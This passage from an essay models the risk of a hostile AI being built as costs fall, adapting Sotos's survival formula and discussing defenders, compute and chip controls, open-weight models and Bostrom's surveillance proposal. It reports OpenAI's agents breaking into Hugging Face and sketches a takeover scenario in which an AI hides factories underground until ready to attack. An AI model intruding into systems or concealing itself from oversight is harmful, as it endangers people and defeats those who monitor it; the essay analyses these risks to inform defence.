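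(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years.

The formula is the attempts model with *E* in place of *N* × *c*, the number of successionists with the means, and *P* in place of *a*. In the first example above, the median wait for an attempt is about 700 years. Once half of the successionists have the means, it falls to about 1.4 years, or to about 140 years if only one in a million of those with the means would try each year.

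Sotos put *E* at about two when he wrote, because the leaders of the United States and Russia each had a nuclear arsenal that could end civilisation. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he counted about 1.5 million people who had published research on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, of whom almost 180,000 had written five or more papers. He accepts that far fewer were engineering organisms. But if a few new inventions gave 10,000 people the power to end civilisation, and each had a one in 10 million chance of using it each year, the chance of one of them doing so would reach 1% in about ten years.

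Sotos also imagines a future in which a million hospital workers routinely write genetic programs and package them into viruses to treat patients. Keeping the ten-year risk of disaster at 1% would then require each worker to have less than a one in a billion chance of causing one each year. He doubts that human nature allows this. His *P* includes accidents and stupidity as well as malice, so it should be higher than *a*, which covers only deliberate attempts by successionists.

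The wait is much shorter if the number of people with the means keeps growing. Sotos finds that if *E* grows by just 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190. The means to build an AI could spread much faster than that. If the number of successionists with the means in the first example started at ten and doubled every year, his formula gives a median wait for an attempt of about nine years instead of about 700. By then, nearly half of the 10,000 would have the means.

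Sotos suggests adding up the expected attempts from separate groups of people, each with its own size and likelihood of trying. Suppose 5,000 successionists have the means to build such an AI, and one in a million of them would try each year. They would make one attempt every 200 years on average. Now suppose AI has become so cheap that 10 million other people have the means, and one in a billion of them would try each year, out of hatred or despair. This group would make an attempt every 100 years on average, twice as often as the successionists, although each member is a thousand times less likely to try.

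Successionists matter most while AI is expensive to build, because they are unusually common among the people who can build it. As it gets cheaper, more of the rest of the population can build it too, and the risk depends less on what anyone thinks about humanity's successors.

Sotos argues that his results are, if anything, optimistic, because letting *P* vary around its average would make survival shorter. That is true if some people are more dangerous than others, but not if we are uncertain about the average itself. Suppose we think *a* is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million, and that half of the 10,000 successionists have the means. The chance of an attempt within ten years is then halfway between 99% and 5%, or about 52%. Averaging the two rates first and putting the result into the formula would give 92%.

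### Defenders and late starts

Cheap AI would also help people trying to stop a hostile AI. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week.

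There is a little evidence that defenders are coping so far. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident, despite the release of much more capable models. But the surveys were only a few months apart, and they would probably miss attacks on companies and governments.

Sotos points out that, as well as developing a remedy, defenders against germs must detect the attack, make perhaps billions of doses and get them to people before the disease takes hold. Software defenders have an advantage because copying a repair is almost free, but organisations still have to install it. They have less time to do so because open-weight models lag only briefly behind frontier ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports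 AISI's warning about this.

Late builders would also face systems stronger than their own. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cybersecurity when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A small builder who trained a system from scratch would be much further behind. If the cost of building a given system fell fivefold each year, a $1 billion system would cost $1 million after 4.3 years. If the cost of the leading systems kept rising 3.5-fold a year, each would by then cost more than $200 billion, assuming anybody could pay for it.

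The best reason to hope that a cheap hostile AI would fail is that stronger AI systems could stop it. This works only if the stronger systems are aligned, their owners use them for defence, and defence is not much harder than attack. Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario where the last condition fails, because an AI could hide its factories underground or far from Earth until it was ready to attack. A weaker AI might manage this if nobody was looking for it.

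Such an AI might not need to beat the strongest AI. If it could design a germ that spread before anyone had a vaccine, people could die while better AIs were still working on a cure.

### Restricting access

Governments could also try to keep *c* low by monitoring big data centres and requiring permission for training runs above some amount of computing power, since a large run needs many specialised chips in one place. *The Closing Window* explains that this gets harder as methods improve, because a dangerous AI then needs less computing power. Governments have to lower the limit, and eventually a builder can use a small cluster that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, such limits would probably be unworkable.

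People can evade chip controls too. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of AI chips into China through Malaysia. Big clusters are easier to find than individual chips, so controls would probably stop a hobbyist's billion-dollar project more reliably than a government's.

Controls on training don't affect a model that anyone can already download. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk doesn't cover open-weight ones. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch what customers do and cut them off, but it can't do either once it has published the weights.

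Bostrom recommends a similar arrangement for biotechnology. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. He also suggests screening the staff of sensitive laboratories while a dangerous technology is still hard to use. This would only work temporarily, but it could give society a few years to build defences. He wants society to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, ideally so that the defences arrive first.

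For AI, screening would probably mean asking about the plans and conduct of people with access to the most capable models. People could easily lie on a test of their opinions, and such a test would punish many who would never act on them. It would also miss would-be builders who weren't successionists.

If a technology became so easy to use that nobody could restrict it, Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing could prevent disaster. He describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts the police to suspicious activity. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He mentions its very serious potential downsides but mostly leaves them aside. One is that whoever controlled it would have enormous power over everyone else.

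Whether such a system could be justified depends heavily on *a*, the fraction of successionists with the means who would try each year. The system might look necessary if *a* were one in 10,000 and absurd if it were one in a million, and nobody yet knows which is closer.

### An attempt is not a success

Sotos assumes that any attempt to end civilisation succeeds. That is far too pessimistic for a hostile AI, so the model also needs the chance *s* that an attempt succeeds. With five attempts expected in ten years, the chance of at least one success is about 39% if one attempt in ten works, and about 5% if one in a hundred does. These numbers are invented too, and *s* is no easier to estimate than *a*, because nobody has made a serious attempt.

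An earlier model of germ attacks shows how much it can matter whether the first attack ends humanity. As Sotos describes it, J. Cooper imagined 10 billion people, each with a one in 10 million chance each year of releasing a germ that kills half of the population on average. He found that humanity would last about 8,000 years. With the same numbers, the formula that treats the first attack as the end gives a median of about six hours. Humanity lasts longer in Cooper's model because an attack leaves survivors, the population can grow back, and a smaller population contains fewer attackers.

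A successful AI attack might leave no survivors who could recover, since the hostile AI would still be in power. A failed attempt would leave survivors, who would probably act differently afterwards. Governments might ban open-weight releases, search for hidden data centres and watch successionists more closely, all of which would lower *c*. A spectacular failure could also raise *a* by showing others that somebody had tried. Bostrom expects a first attack with easy nuclear bombs to put the idea into more people's heads in this way.

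The chance of success would also change over time. An attempt with today's agents would almost certainly fail, as ChaosGPT did. As models improve, an attempt with the same few lines of instructions could become more dangerous even if its maker learned nothing new and spent no more money. Better defences would lower the chance of success, so whether *s* rises or falls depends on whether models or defences improve faster.
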